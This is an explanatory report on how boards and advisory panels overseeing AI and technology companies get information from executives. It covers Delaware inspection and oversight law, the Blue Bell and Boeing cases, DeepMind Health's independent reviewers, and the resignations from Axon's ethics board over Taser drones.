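# What executives tell the boards and panels that oversee AI companies

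## What boards and outside panels are entitled to know

When OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, some members of its board learned of the launch from Twitter, according to Helen Toner, a director at the time. The board had the power to dismiss the company's chief executive.

Economists use the term "information asymmetry" when one party to a relationship knows relevant things that the other does not. In a company, the executives usually know more than their overseers, the bodies whose job is to supervise or review them. AI companies have two main kinds of overseer. A board of directors has legal authority over a corporation, including the power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. An advisory panel is a group of outside experts that a company sets up to review or advise, and it has only the powers that the company grants it. An "ethics board" is often an advisory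 panel rather than a board of directors.

Executives can safely know some things that their directors don't, since directors would have to do the executives' jobs to know everything. The practical question is which facts must reach an overseer, by when and by what route.

### Five failures that look alike

When directors or panel members complain that nobody told them something, they may mean any of five things. Suppose a company is about to release an AI model.

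If a chief executive tells the board on Friday about a model that went on sale on Monday, the directors can no longer change the decision to release it, even if everything they hear is true and complete. The remedy is to set a deadline for informing the board before the release.

A director may learn of a planned release secondhand, from a friend at a rival firm. The news may arrive in good time, but the director heard it by luck. The other directors may not have heard it at all, and none of them can tell how accurate it is. A deadline alone doesn't address this, so executives also need an obligation to tell the whole board themselves.

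A chief executive might tell the board that the safety team has approved a model, knowing that it has not. Under a stricter briefing rule, the directors would only hear the false claim sooner. The board needs a source of information that does not pass through the executives it oversees, such as a safety lead who reports directly to the directors or an auditor they hire.

A panel might see only part of a company, reading every file on a model's medical uses and none on its military uses. The files may be honest, firsthand and promptly delivered, but an auditor with access to the same files wouldn't learn about the military uses either, so the panel needs a wider mandate.

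Executives may not know about a problem themselves. Suppose an engineer finds that a safety test never ran and tells a manager, who tells no one. The chief executive then assures the board in good faith that all is well. Requiring executives to pass on what they know would not help here, because they do not know about the missed test. The company needs an internal channel for reporting bad news to senior management, preferably one that does not stop at the chief executive.

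When a chief executive tells the board that an unsafe model is safe, directors may not be able to tell whether the executive lied or didn't know. If they assume a lie, they may dismiss someone and leave faulty internal reporting in place. They may also make the opposite mistake and set up a new reporting process that runs through the person who misled them.

### What a director can demand to see

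An information right is an overseer's enforceable entitlement to learn something, whether under a law, a contract or a charter. Directors of American companies have a strong one by default. Much of the relevant law is Delaware's because many large companies, including OpenAI's parent, are incorporated there.

Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation statute lets any director examine the company's books and other records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for corporate disputes, to order the inspection. The company then has to prove that the purpose is improper. *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records*, a note by the law firm Duane Morris on a 2019 case involving the pizza chain Papa John's, quotes the court as calling this right "virtually unfettered".

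Stockholders have a weaker right to inspect a company's books and records than directors do, as Delaware Business Court Insider's *Court of Chancery Reaffirms Directors' Broad Books-And-Records Inspection Rights* (2019) explains. In March 2025, Delaware's legislature weakened it further. Stockholders can now obtain little beyond formal documents such as minutes and board materials. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* points out that the list omits informal email. The provision for directors still covers "other corporate records", and the new limits on what a court may order apply only to suits by stockholders. That difference matters for an AI company because an argument over a safety test is more likely to be recorded in messages than in minutes.

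Directors may also rely on what they are told instead of exercising their right to inspect. Section 141 of Delaware's corporation statute, *Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum; committees*, places a corporation's affairs under its board's direction. Subsection (e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees, board committees or carefully chosen experts. Boards need some such rule because a dozen part-time directors cannot recheck every figure. But the rule also removes one reason to check, since a director who sincerely believes a false report faces much the same personal liability as one who received a true report.

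### The same rules in a nonprofit

OpenAI's parent is a Delaware nonprofit with no stockholders. Its founders set it up in December 2015 under a *Certificate of Incorporation of a Non-Stock Corporation* (2015). A statute full of references to stock might therefore seem not to apply to it.

Directors of a Delaware nonprofit can inspect its records on the same terms as directors of other Delaware corporations. The Delaware Code's *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024) replaces "stockholders" with "members" and "directors" with "members of the governing body", except in certain listed sections. Section 220, which covers inspection, is on neither the general list of exceptions nor the extra one for nonprofits. Section 141, which includes the protection for good-faith reliance, has its own clause extending it to nonstock corporations unless the certificate of incorporation provides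 otherwise.

OpenAI's case is more complicated because the parent is a nonprofit and a for-profit subsidiary makes the products. Section 220 expressly gives stockholders access to some records of subsidiaries, but the sentence on directors does not mention subsidiaries. A director of the parent who wanted the subsidiary's test results could argue that the parent holds or controls them, though the text does not settle the point. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and that the nonprofit would control it and own a large share. As a stockholder, the nonprofit could demand records itself, within the narrower limits that now bind stockholders.

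The larger difference is who can challenge a board that neglects its job. In an ordinary company, stockholders can sue the directors on the company's behalf. If a nonprofit names no members, its members are whoever elects the governing body, according to Fox Rothschild's *Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Brings Clarity to Nonstock Corporations*. The directors are therefore the members when they choose their own successors.

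State attorneys general fill the gap. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware as protectors of the public, which is the charity's beneficiary. Delaware's attorney general spent more than a year on the restructuring before declaring no objection, according to that office's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) counts 20 concessions obtained by the two offices. An attorney general can therefore put strong pressure on a nonprofit, but has to learn of a problem first and is further removed from the company than its directors are.

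### The duty to build a system

Directors need not use their rights to inspect, but Delaware's courts also require them to oversee how information reaches the board. In a 1996 case about the health-care company Caremark, Chancellor William Allen wrote that a board must satisfy itself in good faith that the company has a reporting system adequate to bring it the right information in time. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the idea in 2006 and set out two ways to breach the duty. Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, cutting themselves off from news of problems.

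For years plaintiffs almost always lost such cases, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Chief Justice Leo Strine let one go forward. It concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream was contaminated with the bacterium listeria and killed three people in 2015. The court had only a stockholder's complaint and the company documents behind it, and at that stage it had to draw fair inferences in the stockholder's favour. The account that follows therefore consists of allegations that were not tested at trial.

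Blue Bell's managers received five positive listeria test results in 2013 and ten in 2014. An outside laboratory reported presumptive positives twice in January 2014, but the minutes of the 29 January board meeting don't mention them. More tests came back positive in April, and that month's minutes record a brief discussion of plant operations and a good report from the state's environmental regulator. In September the directors heard that a sanitation audit had gone well. They first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after the company began recalling products.

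The directors received favourable information about food safety, but they had no committee responsible for the subject, no regular slot for it on the agenda and no rule that managers had to report on it. They argued that managers had regularly briefed them on operations. Strine replied that managers touch on operations at every board meeting of every company, so the duty would mean nothing if that were enough. Compliance with food regulations did not count as a system for informing the board either.

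Two years later Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn (2021) applied the same reasoning to aircraft in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a program called MCAS had forced the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing's own analysis had found that this could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but the directors did not receive that analysis. These facts again come from a complaint, though one that drew on the board's emails and minutes.

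All five failures appear in the Boeing case. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the board about the October crash a week after it happened, in a half-page message that did not mention MCAS. A director, Arthur Collins, then forwarded him a summary of press coverage, including a *Wall Street Journal* report that Boeing had not told airlines and pilots about MCAS. Muilenburg answered that the report was "categorically false". His monthly updates covered production, deliveries and finances, and mentioned safety only in passing. Boeing's main internal channel for safety complaints, its Safety Review Board, operated below the level of the most senior officers and had no link to the directors. Some employees' warnings got to senior management, but none reached the board.

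After the first crash, regulators estimated that an unmodified fleet would have another fatal crash every two to three years, and Boeing agreed in its own assessment. Management kept telling the board that the aircraft was safe. The directors held their first call about the crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. In February 2019, two weeks before the second crash, they decided to put off any investigation of their own.

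In an email after the second crash, Collins recalled that each board meeting at the medical-device maker Medtronic had opened with product quality and safety, before any talk of finances. Zurn treated this as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing. Boeing's board agreed to settle the case for $237.5 million before it reached trial, JD Supra reported.

### How high the bar is

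These two cases are exceptions. Judges in Delaware still call the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Plaintiffs have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Showing that the directors were careless, or that a disaster happened, is not enough. The court asks whether they tried to set up a reasonable system, not whether it worked.

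Strine lists several failed suits that show how much latitude this leaves directors. One concerned a bank that paid $50 million after its employees broke money-laundering rules. Another concerned the losses and deaths that followed failures at General Motors. The judge in that case said the company had a system for reporting risk to the board, and the plaintiffs merely thought it should have been better. A third suit failed even though managers had deliberately hidden the wrongdoing from the board's audit committee. Deception by executives tends to protect directors in court, because directors who were fooled have not acted in bad faith.

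So the duty requires a board to try to stay informed, but does not guarantee that it will be. How the duty would apply to an AI developer is uncertain. The safety of its models is arguably as central to such a company as safe ice cream was to Blue Bell. But Strine and Zurn both wrote about businesses under detailed outside regulation, and both tied the board's duty to legal compliance as well as to safety. A developer's lawyers would point out that far fewer rules govern the release of a model.

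### Panels start with nothing

Delaware law gives an advisory panel no right to information from the company. Section 220(d) gives the right to inspect company records to directors. Under section 141, a committee that exercises the board's powers must consist of directors, so a group of outside experts cannot be one. The Delaware Code's clause on reliance does cover such experts, but only as people whose opinions directors may rely on.

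OpenAI's letter to California's attorney general mentions both an advisory commission and a board with the power to make decisions. The letter says that the company created the commission, made up of respected leaders, to advise its leadership, and that the nonprofit's board had decided to keep control of the enterprise.

An outside panel is entitled to whatever information the company promised in the panel's contract or charter. The company may promise documents, interviews with staff or notice of new products, or it may promise only meetings. If the company breaks a promise, the panel can enforce it only if the promise was binding and the panel has the legal standing and money to do so. Otherwise, its members can complain in public or resign.

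### A right to inspect and a duty to brief

An overseer's rights to information differ in who has to act first. A right to inspect lets the overseer see records or get answers on request, while a duty to brief requires executives to tell the overseer certain things by a set time, without being asked.

An overseer must already suspect something to use a right to inspect. A director can demand the report on a failed safety test, but has no reason to ask without having heard of the test, and a request for everything would produce more than anyone could read. Boeing's directors had Delaware's generous inspection right throughout, but before the first crash they would hardly have known to search for the term "MCAS". Zurn found no sign in the company's records that any of them had sought further written information about MCAS between the two crashes, even after newspapers had named it.

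A duty to brief removes that obstacle, and District of Columbia law imposes a general one. Under the D.C. Code's *Standards of conduct for officers*, officers must inform the superior, board or committee they report to of anything within their functions that they know to be material. Delaware's statute has no such provision, although the state's judges have derived some reporting obligations from officers' general duty of loyalty. The reporting protocol that Strine found missing at Blue Bell would also have imposed a duty to brief, but the directors had to create it themselves.

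The District's wording also has limits. It does not cover what an officer does not know, so it does not help when a warning stops at a middle manager. An officer who reports to the chief executive can satisfy it by telling only the chief executive. The officer must also judge what is material, and this is where an honest executive can most easily go wrong. Someone who regards a launch as a minor product update will see nothing to report.

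A board can specify in advance which events executives must report, rather than leaving that to their judgment. For instance, it could require two weeks' notice before any public release of a new model. Delaware directors can do this without new legislation, because Section 142 of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets the bylaws or a board resolution set officers' duties. A majority vote at an ordinary board meeting can be enough.

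## DeepMind Health's independent reviewers, 2016 to 2018

In 2016 the London AI company DeepMind set up an advisory panel to scrutinise its health business. Its members could speak freely to the press, read the company's hospital contracts without redactions and hire their own auditors at DeepMind's expense. The members knew of no other company that had set up an independent panel in this way. Less than three years later, the team behind the main product was moving to Google and the panel was about to close.

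### The app and the patient records

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and both now belong to the holding company Alphabet. In July 2015 DeepMind began working with the Royal Free London, a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and in February 2016 it launched a division called DeepMind Health. Its first product was Streams, a mobile app that alerted doctors and nurses when blood tests suggested acute kidney injury, which is sudden kidney damage that often causes no symptoms. The alerts came from a standard NHS formula, not AI.

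The Royal Free hospital trust sent DeepMind the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients in October and November 2015 so that it could test the app. *New Scientist* revealed the arrangement in 2016. According to Kwon's *Google's DeepMind, UK's NHS Criticized for Sharing Data*, the patients had not given proper consent. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken data-protection law. Fortune (2019) reported that DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman apologised too, although the finding was against the trust.

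Accounts differ on whether the panel was a response to this row. Research Professional News described it as one. DeepMind (2017) wrote that it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". DeepMind announced the panel along with the health division in February 2016, two months before the *New Scientist* article. But the Science Media Centre, which arranges briefings for journalists, dates the invitations to June, two months after it. So DeepMind probably planned the panel before the criticism and recruited the reviewers afterwards. Either way, DeepMind had already received the records, so the reviewers could only assess that decision in retrospect.

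### The terms

Suleyman chose the nine original members himself. None had worked with him before, and many had never met him. They included the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge and the kidney specialist Donal O'Donoghue, and they elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as chair. None was an expert in data protection, as the head of a professional association in that field pointed out to Quartz.

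The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) set out its terms in its first annual report. It had its own secretariat, set its own agenda and controlled a budget of £50,000 a year from DeepMind, which agreed to pay more when the first year's spending came to £59,315. The panel met four times a year, and its only obligation was to publish an annual report. Members signed a short pledge instead of a confidentiality agreement, though Suleyman admitted in the first report that DeepMind's lawyers "took a little more convincing". Members were unpaid at first, but DeepMind later agreed to pay each of them £6,157 a year, the standard rate for an NHS non-executive director.

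DeepMind described the panel's access as very broad. *Independent Reviewers*, DeepMind Health's reply to the panel's first report, says that members could "ask any questions, explore any areas". Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, wrote that the reviewers had "full access to our work". DeepMind's question-and-answer sheet for the media adds that reviewers could inspect the log of every access to patient data.

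The reviewers had a broad right to inspect, but neither annual report mentions a duty for DeepMind to brief them. The only notice period applied to the reviewers, who by 2018 had agreed to warn DeepMind at least five working days before publishing any findings outside the annual report, so that the company could respond. DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final say over new panel members.

### What the outside experts found

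The reviewers chose their own experts and wrote the instructions for each study. The most important question was whether DeepMind had handled the Royal Free's records lawfully, and they put it to Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve. They asked him whether DeepMind had been a data controller, which decides how personal data is used, or only a data processor, which handles it on a controller's behalf. They also asked whether the company had broken the Data Protection Act or breached confidence, and whether the redactions in its published contracts were appropriate.

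DeepMind gave Mills & Reeve unredacted documents and offered to answer questions. Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor, and found no evidence that it had breached confidence or its contracts with the hospital. But he thought DeepMind had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with other data. The Information Commissioner later agreed that DeepMind had been a processor.

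To test security, the panel got quotes from three companies and hired First Base Technologies. Over two weeks, its analysts tested the app, the servers and the connections between DeepMind's systems and others, and they visited the data centre. They found eleven weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium severity. The medium one supposedly let users on the network alter some files on the servers. DeepMind Health replied that only people logged into a server could do that and that it tightly controlled those logins, but it promised to reduce the number of such files.

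Doctors and a statistician assessed the Streams app and two AI research projects, one on eye scans and one on planning radiotherapy. They were positive about the technology's potential but said DeepMind had not always appreciated how hard it would be to introduce in hospitals. Hu-Tech, a consultancy that studies how people use equipment, wanted Streams tested with the least able users in the worst conditions. It also found that clinicians couldn't use the screen in surgical gloves. Simon Denegri, an expert on involving patients in research, urged DeepMind to let the public help generate ideas.

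Some of this work led to changes. When Hu-Tech returned for the second report, it found that DeepMind had added a warning for lost signal and replaced an ambiguous yes/no button. Another specialist, Jane Carthey, examined plans to introduce Streams at a hospital trust in Taunton, but could reach only preliminary conclusions because the app was not yet in use there. Denegri now said DeepMind had "a leadership position" in its field on public involvement.

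### Full access or a limited view

The evidence suggests that the reviewers had wide access to the health division's own files and systems, although the panel is often described as having only a limited view of DeepMind's work. They read the unredacted contracts and letters that DeepMind and the Royal Free had exchanged with the Information Commissioner and the National Data Guardian, the official who advises on the confidentiality of health records. Neither annual report records a request that DeepMind refused. The reviewers described their access a little more cautiously than the company did, calling it "almost unfettered" in 2017 and "broad" in 2018, when DeepMind called it "unrestricted".

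The panel saw much less outside the division. It had no role in reviewing the Royal Free and did not discuss the disputed data transfer with it. First Base tested only systems entirely under DeepMind's control. The panel wrote in its 2017 report that DeepMind did not share patient data with Google "as far as we can ascertain". DeepMind's contracts and systems could support that statement, but the panel does not describe inspecting anything at Google.

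The original agreement shows why the boundary between the companies mattered, because the Royal Free signed it in 2015 with Google UK, not DeepMind. After the press criticism, the hospital and DeepMind replaced it in November 2016 with a contract between themselves. Eight months later, the panel published its objection to the first agreement's lack of clarity. DeepMind Health conceded that it should have given much more detail about the project and the hospital's instructions.

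The reviewers also left some questions unasked. At the press briefing for the first report, Huppert offered an "interpretation" of DeepMind's history with the NHS, in which the company had meant to apply AI to hospital data but retreated when it found the data in poor shape. Quartz asked whether the panel had checked this with DeepMind. Burbidge answered that the panel had not discussed with the company how its plans for the Royal Free had changed. She also told reporters that Streams used a "different kind" of AI, which a DeepMind representative later corrected. Her mistake proves little, because the panel's written report correctly says that the app used no AI. The panel's failure to discuss the change of plans is more serious, because DeepMind's original purpose was central to the controversy and the panel was entitled to ask about it.

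The campaign group medConfidential, which had complained to regulators about the project, argued that the reviewers had avoided everything DeepMind did wrong. The panel had indeed not judged the main issue, which was whether the transfer was lawful. Once its lawyers said that DeepMind was only a processor, it treated that question as a matter for the Royal Free and declined to comment further. Yet Huppert had told medConfidential in a July 2016 email that one of the panel's roles was to confirm that DeepMind's use of patient data met "the highest ethical and regulatory standards", which implied that the panel would judge the transfer itself.

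In the panel's defence, the Information Commissioner was still investigating while the panel worked, and the panel said it did not want to prejudice the result. Its members were also unpaid and had other jobs. But a lack of documents cannot explain its silence on the transfer, since it had seen the contracts and the regulators' letters.

### The question about Alphabet

The second report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), published in June, examined how the company would make money and who could overrule it. The reviewers had discussed the business model with DeepMind in detail and reported that parts of it were still undecided, so they set out possibilities. DeepMind Health might accept losses in Britain and earn its profits abroad. It might exist to build Alphabet's brand or to bring customers to Google's cloud storage, or it might be charitable. Nothing the reviewers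 had seen suggested that the company planned to sell patient data or use it for advertising, and the contracts they had reviewed clearly restricted what it could do with the data.

It is striking that the reviewers didn't know this after two years of access. The most likely explanation is that DeepMind's executives hadn't decided either, so they had no finished plan to share.

The panel then asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet later told it to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could change. The law and the contracts would still apply, but many of DeepMind's commitments went further than the law required, and the panel wondered whether these "could all be ended". DeepMind's website, for example, promised that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but a DeepMind project on breast-cancer screening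 was going to use Google's cloud. The panel thought the cloud was secure, but it warned that some people would see a broken promise and asked DeepMind to explain what "connected" meant.

The reviewers' concern about monopoly was mostly that a hospital that had built its routines around Streams might be unable to leave, even when a rival was cheaper or better. The panel was encouraged that DeepMind used an open standard for exchanging medical data and planned to build Streams from parts that customers could swap. DeepMind added that it did not require its partners to work with it exclusively. A later Financial Times article, reposted by BIIA as *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent review panel*, put the concern more strongly, saying the reviewers feared DeepMind might use its access to data to "drive monopolistic profits" for Alphabet. The panel's annual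 report is milder and says its members did not believe DeepMind had a hidden profit motive.

The chapter ends with three recommendations. DeepMind should be open about its business model. It should specify how it would work with the rest of Alphabet and what data could ever pass between them. It should also look for ways to make its public commitments, even those that are not legally binding, last through a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

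In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, which DeepMind published on 15 June, King (2018) said the company was still developing its business model and would share its ideas once they were further along. It hoped to tie at least part of its charges to the benefits it delivered. King also promised that DeepMind would be clearer about its legal agreements with hospitals and would keep publishing them. He wrote that hospitals controlled the data and that DeepMind could use it only on their instructions.

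That partly answers the question about data, but not the one about Alphabet, which concerned the promises that no contract covered. In his reply, King did not mention strengthening DeepMind Health's separation from Alphabet.

DeepMind had reason to know that people cared about its plans. In the self-assessment printed in the panel's report, it wrote that patients, members of the public and health workers at workshops had been less interested in published contracts than in the company's "roadmap and priorities".

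### November 2018

On 13 November 2018, five months after that reply, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and his two co-authors presented the move as a way to reach far more patients and said hospitals would keep control of their data. The announcement does not mention the panel or who decided on the move, or when.

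According to The Verge (2018), DeepMind kept its medical research and gave up the part of the business that served hospitals directly. Fortune reported that Suleyman, who had appointed the reviewers, lost day-to-day control of the health unit. The panel had asked in June about decisions by new owners and about new managers, and DeepMind Health had to deal with versions of both within months.

A company spokesperson told the Financial Times that the panel was designed for a British entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global one. A person close to the situation said the panel would be shut down. Slashdot's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements* cites an April 2019 Wall Street Journal report that Google was disbanding the panel after disagreements about its effectiveness. In September 2019, DeepMind confirmed that its health team had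 joined Google Health.

Critics saw the transfer as a broken promise. Julia Powles, a legal researcher at New York University, told the Financial Times that DeepMind's assurances about Google had been meaningless without a contract behind them. Sam Smith of medConfidential told The Verge that DeepMind had insisted it would not give data to Google, but that this had not stopped Alphabet from giving Google the whole health business. Huppert, by then the panel's former chair, disagreed that patients had lost anything and said that the records remained under the hospitals' strict control.

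The public record does not show whether the reviewers knew about the move in advance. In his published comments, Huppert discusses patient data but not when he or his former colleagues heard the news, and no other reviewer is on record about it. Their question about Alphabet shows that they had foreseen the risk, but not that anyone had told them of a plan. It is also unclear whether King knew of one when he replied to them in June.

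Complete access to DeepMind Health's files could not have shown the reviewers what executives at Google or Alphabet were considering. If DeepMind Health had been required to brief the reviewers, it could have told them about the move only after its own managers learned of it. Earlier warning would have required a commitment from the parent company, and neither of the reviewers' reports describes one.

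## Axon's AI ethics board and the Taser drone announcement, 2018 to 2022

Axon, an American supplier of police equipment, promised to consult its outside experts before it launched products that raised ethical concerns. It largely kept that promise for four years, but in 2022 it gave the experts about two days' notice of a plan to put Taser-armed drones in schools.

Axon makes the Taser, a weapon that fires barbed probes and uses electricity to make a person's muscles contract. About 94% of American police agencies issue it, according to *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report by nine former members of the company's AI ethics board. Axon is also the country's largest producer of police body cameras and runs an online platform where agencies keep their footage and other digital evidence.

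### What Axon promised

Axon set up its AI ethics board in April 2018 to advise on AI products for the police. The board had no role in approving the products. In its launch announcement, Axon wrote that it owed the public transparency and accountability in developing AI and would publish one or two reports a year on the board's work.

About 40 civil-rights groups wrote to the new board that month, calling live face recognition on body cameras unethical under any policy. Most of the civil-liberties and racial-justice advocates whom Axon invited to join the board refused, some because members had to sign confidentiality agreements. The agreements covered products in development, and members could discuss a product freely once Axon had made it public.

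The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) sets out the other terms. The board then had eleven members, including former police chiefs, lawyers and computer scientists. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. It also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, which drafted the agendas and helped write the report. The centre's director, the law professor Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

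The board's operating principles were six commitments by Axon. Most were technical, such as explaining what data a model had learned from. The first was about consultation. When Axon was considering a new technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, it would ensure the board had a chance to discuss the pros and cons. If a product raised ethical concerns, Axon would also discuss it with the board "before launching" it.

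The principles required Axon to brief the board, but they set no minimum notice period, did not define a launch, and gave the board no remedy if the company failed to comply. Employees could take concerns to either an Axon manager outside the AI team's chain of command or Tracy Ann Kosa, a board member who met with staff. The board could therefore, in principle, hear about a project through Kosa without going through Axon's executives.

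### Face recognition, 2018 to 2019

At first Axon briefed the board so thoroughly that its presentations left little time for discussion. Members learned about one product shortly before the meeting where they were to discuss it, which they attributed to the rush of setting up a new board. Axon then began sending short videos in advance and scheduling meetings around its development timetable. In June 2019 the board reported that the company had answered every request for information.

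The board spent more time on face recognition than on any other technology. A subcommittee held calls between meetings and asked Axon detailed questions about what its cameras could do. Members and employees then examined three uses they expected to be among the less controversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten a licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list.

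Each proposed use of face matching turned out to be harder than it looked. Most open warrants in America are for minor offences, for instance, so police could easily end up using a tool meant for catching dangerous fugitives to arrest people with unpaid fines. The technology also made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. The board concluded that face matching was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras, and that Axon should not develop face-matching products.

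Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, accepted the advice. Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* quotes him as saying Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time".

Axon had consulted the board early, as promised, and did what it recommended. The recommendation was also fairly easy to follow. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were building face matching into a product, so Smith did not have to cancel a launch. Axon later withdrew a software tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected. It rejected the board's advice on other occasions, and members accepted that it was entitled to.

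### A year on a police drone

In 2021 Axon told the board it planned to develop ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. The members quickly ruled out some uses, including border patrols and crowd control at protests. With Axon's agreement, they limited their review to the use they found most persuasive, which was confronting someone with a weapon. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers in that situation often use a gun instead. A Taser on a drone might let them keep their distance without killing anyone.

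A subcommittee did the research and consulted Axon's staff. The board then designed a pilot programme with every safeguard it wanted, so that members could vote on something specific. The programme would require local lawmakers to authorise the drones, officers to be at the scene, a supervisor to unlock the weapon, and a human to then decide on each shot. Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce violence, and the results were mixed. In one study of Chicago's police, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, with no matching fall in the use of guns.

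The board voted eight to four against the pilot. The four supporters pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. The majority took the possible reduction in shootings seriously but doubted that the safeguards would hold up across some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality. In The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*, Friedman called the meeting "easily our most fraught."

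The Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION* dates the vote to May 2022. Friedman and colleagues place it less than three weeks before Axon's announcement on 2 June, and Axon says the board's review came before the mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, on 14 May. If both are right, the board voted on about 13 May.

Its members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, and they had started on a public report explaining their reasons.

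### From Uvalde to the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Police waited more than an hour before confronting him.

A week later, on 31 May, an Axon employee emailed Friedman to say that the company would develop Taser drones after all and present them as an answer to school shootings. According to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022), the board had about 48 hours to respond. Friedman called an emergency video meeting late that night and repeatedly urged the company not to proceed. He later said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that he had "begged Rick" not to go public without consulting the board.

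Smith announced the plan on the morning of Thursday 2 June. In its press release, Axon (2022) said it had "formally begun development" of the drones, with a working proof of concept due in 2023 and a full system in 2024. Schools would share their camera feeds with the emergency services, and a remote operator would fly a drone at the attacker and fire the Taser. Axon's executives said the drones might be kept in school ceilings behind protective covers.

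The press release disclosed that most of the board had voted against police use of such drones, though Protocol noted that this came about 1,200 words in. The release also said Axon had asked the board to "re-engage" in light of the shootings. Hours later, after a wave of criticism, Axon tweeted the board's full response, which condemned the decision.

On Friday 3 June Smith answered questions on Reddit. By Sunday a board member, Wael Abd-Almageed, had told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. According to UAS Vision, which reprinted the Reuters report, Smith said later on Sunday that Axon was "pausing work on this project". The nine published their resignation on Monday 6 June, so Axon announced the pause after the resignations were reported but before they were formal.

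In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine wrote that they had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement. They accused Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult them, and many felt it was trading on the shootings in Uvalde and Buffalo.

Sources disagree about how many members the board had. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), the press release issued with the resignations, gives 13, as does Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). Twelve is the better figure, because Friedman and colleagues, who sat on the board and had months to check, write that nine of its twelve members resigned and that eight of the twelve had opposed the pilot. WIRED's *Axon's Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board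 Resignations* counts four people who did not sign the resignation letter but names only three, all former police leaders.

The board split slightly differently over the resignations than over the pilot. Smith said on Reddit that the board's former police chiefs had supported the drone proposal. If he meant all three members who stayed, the fourth vote in favour came from Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser from Chicago, who resigned with the eight opponents. She told The Record that the school plan felt "fanciful" and like an emotional response, so she may have been objecting to the plan as much as to how Axon had handled the board.

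### What the board knew

Axon's advisers had known about the drone concept for more than a year and had designed detailed rules for it. Smith had also described using drones in schools in his 2019 book *The End of Killing*. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that using drones as a solution to mass shootings had come up briefly, so The Markup goes slightly too far in reporting that the board had never considered it.

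But the former members said that Axon had never asked them to review the idea and that they had not proposed safeguards for it. They did not know until 31 May that Axon had decided to pursue it and would announce it within days.

Unlike the pilot, the school plan depended on live camera surveillance, which the board had warned Axon against for years. It also used a remote operator, whereas the board had wanted officers at the scene. Board members doubted that the plan would work, because school attackers often wear body armour, which can stop a Taser, and shut themselves in classrooms. Axon later suggested cutting holes in the doors so the drones could get in.

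This was mainly a case of late notice, one of the five failures an overseer may complain of. The email was accurate and came from the company itself, but Axon sent it after it had already decided to make an announcement.

Smith also lacked information when he made the announcement. He knew how the board had voted, but its members had not yet had a chance to give him their full case against even the narrower police pilot. Axon's staff had worked with the subcommittee throughout, so the company almost certainly knew the main concerns.

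### Smith's defence

Smith said the announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation". He told the Associated Press he had gone public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police response in Uvalde. In the statement announcing the pause, which Government Fleet quotes, he conceded that Axon's passion for stopping mass shootings had "led us to move quickly". He described drones in schools as "an idea, not a product" and said the delivery date was only meant to show what could be possible.

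Smith's explanation dates from the time of the announcement. Axon promised a public discussion in its press release of 2 June, and Smith invited questions on Reddit the next day. Even Danielle Citron, a law professor who resigned from the board, told Protocol she believed his real aim was to reduce deaths from bullets.

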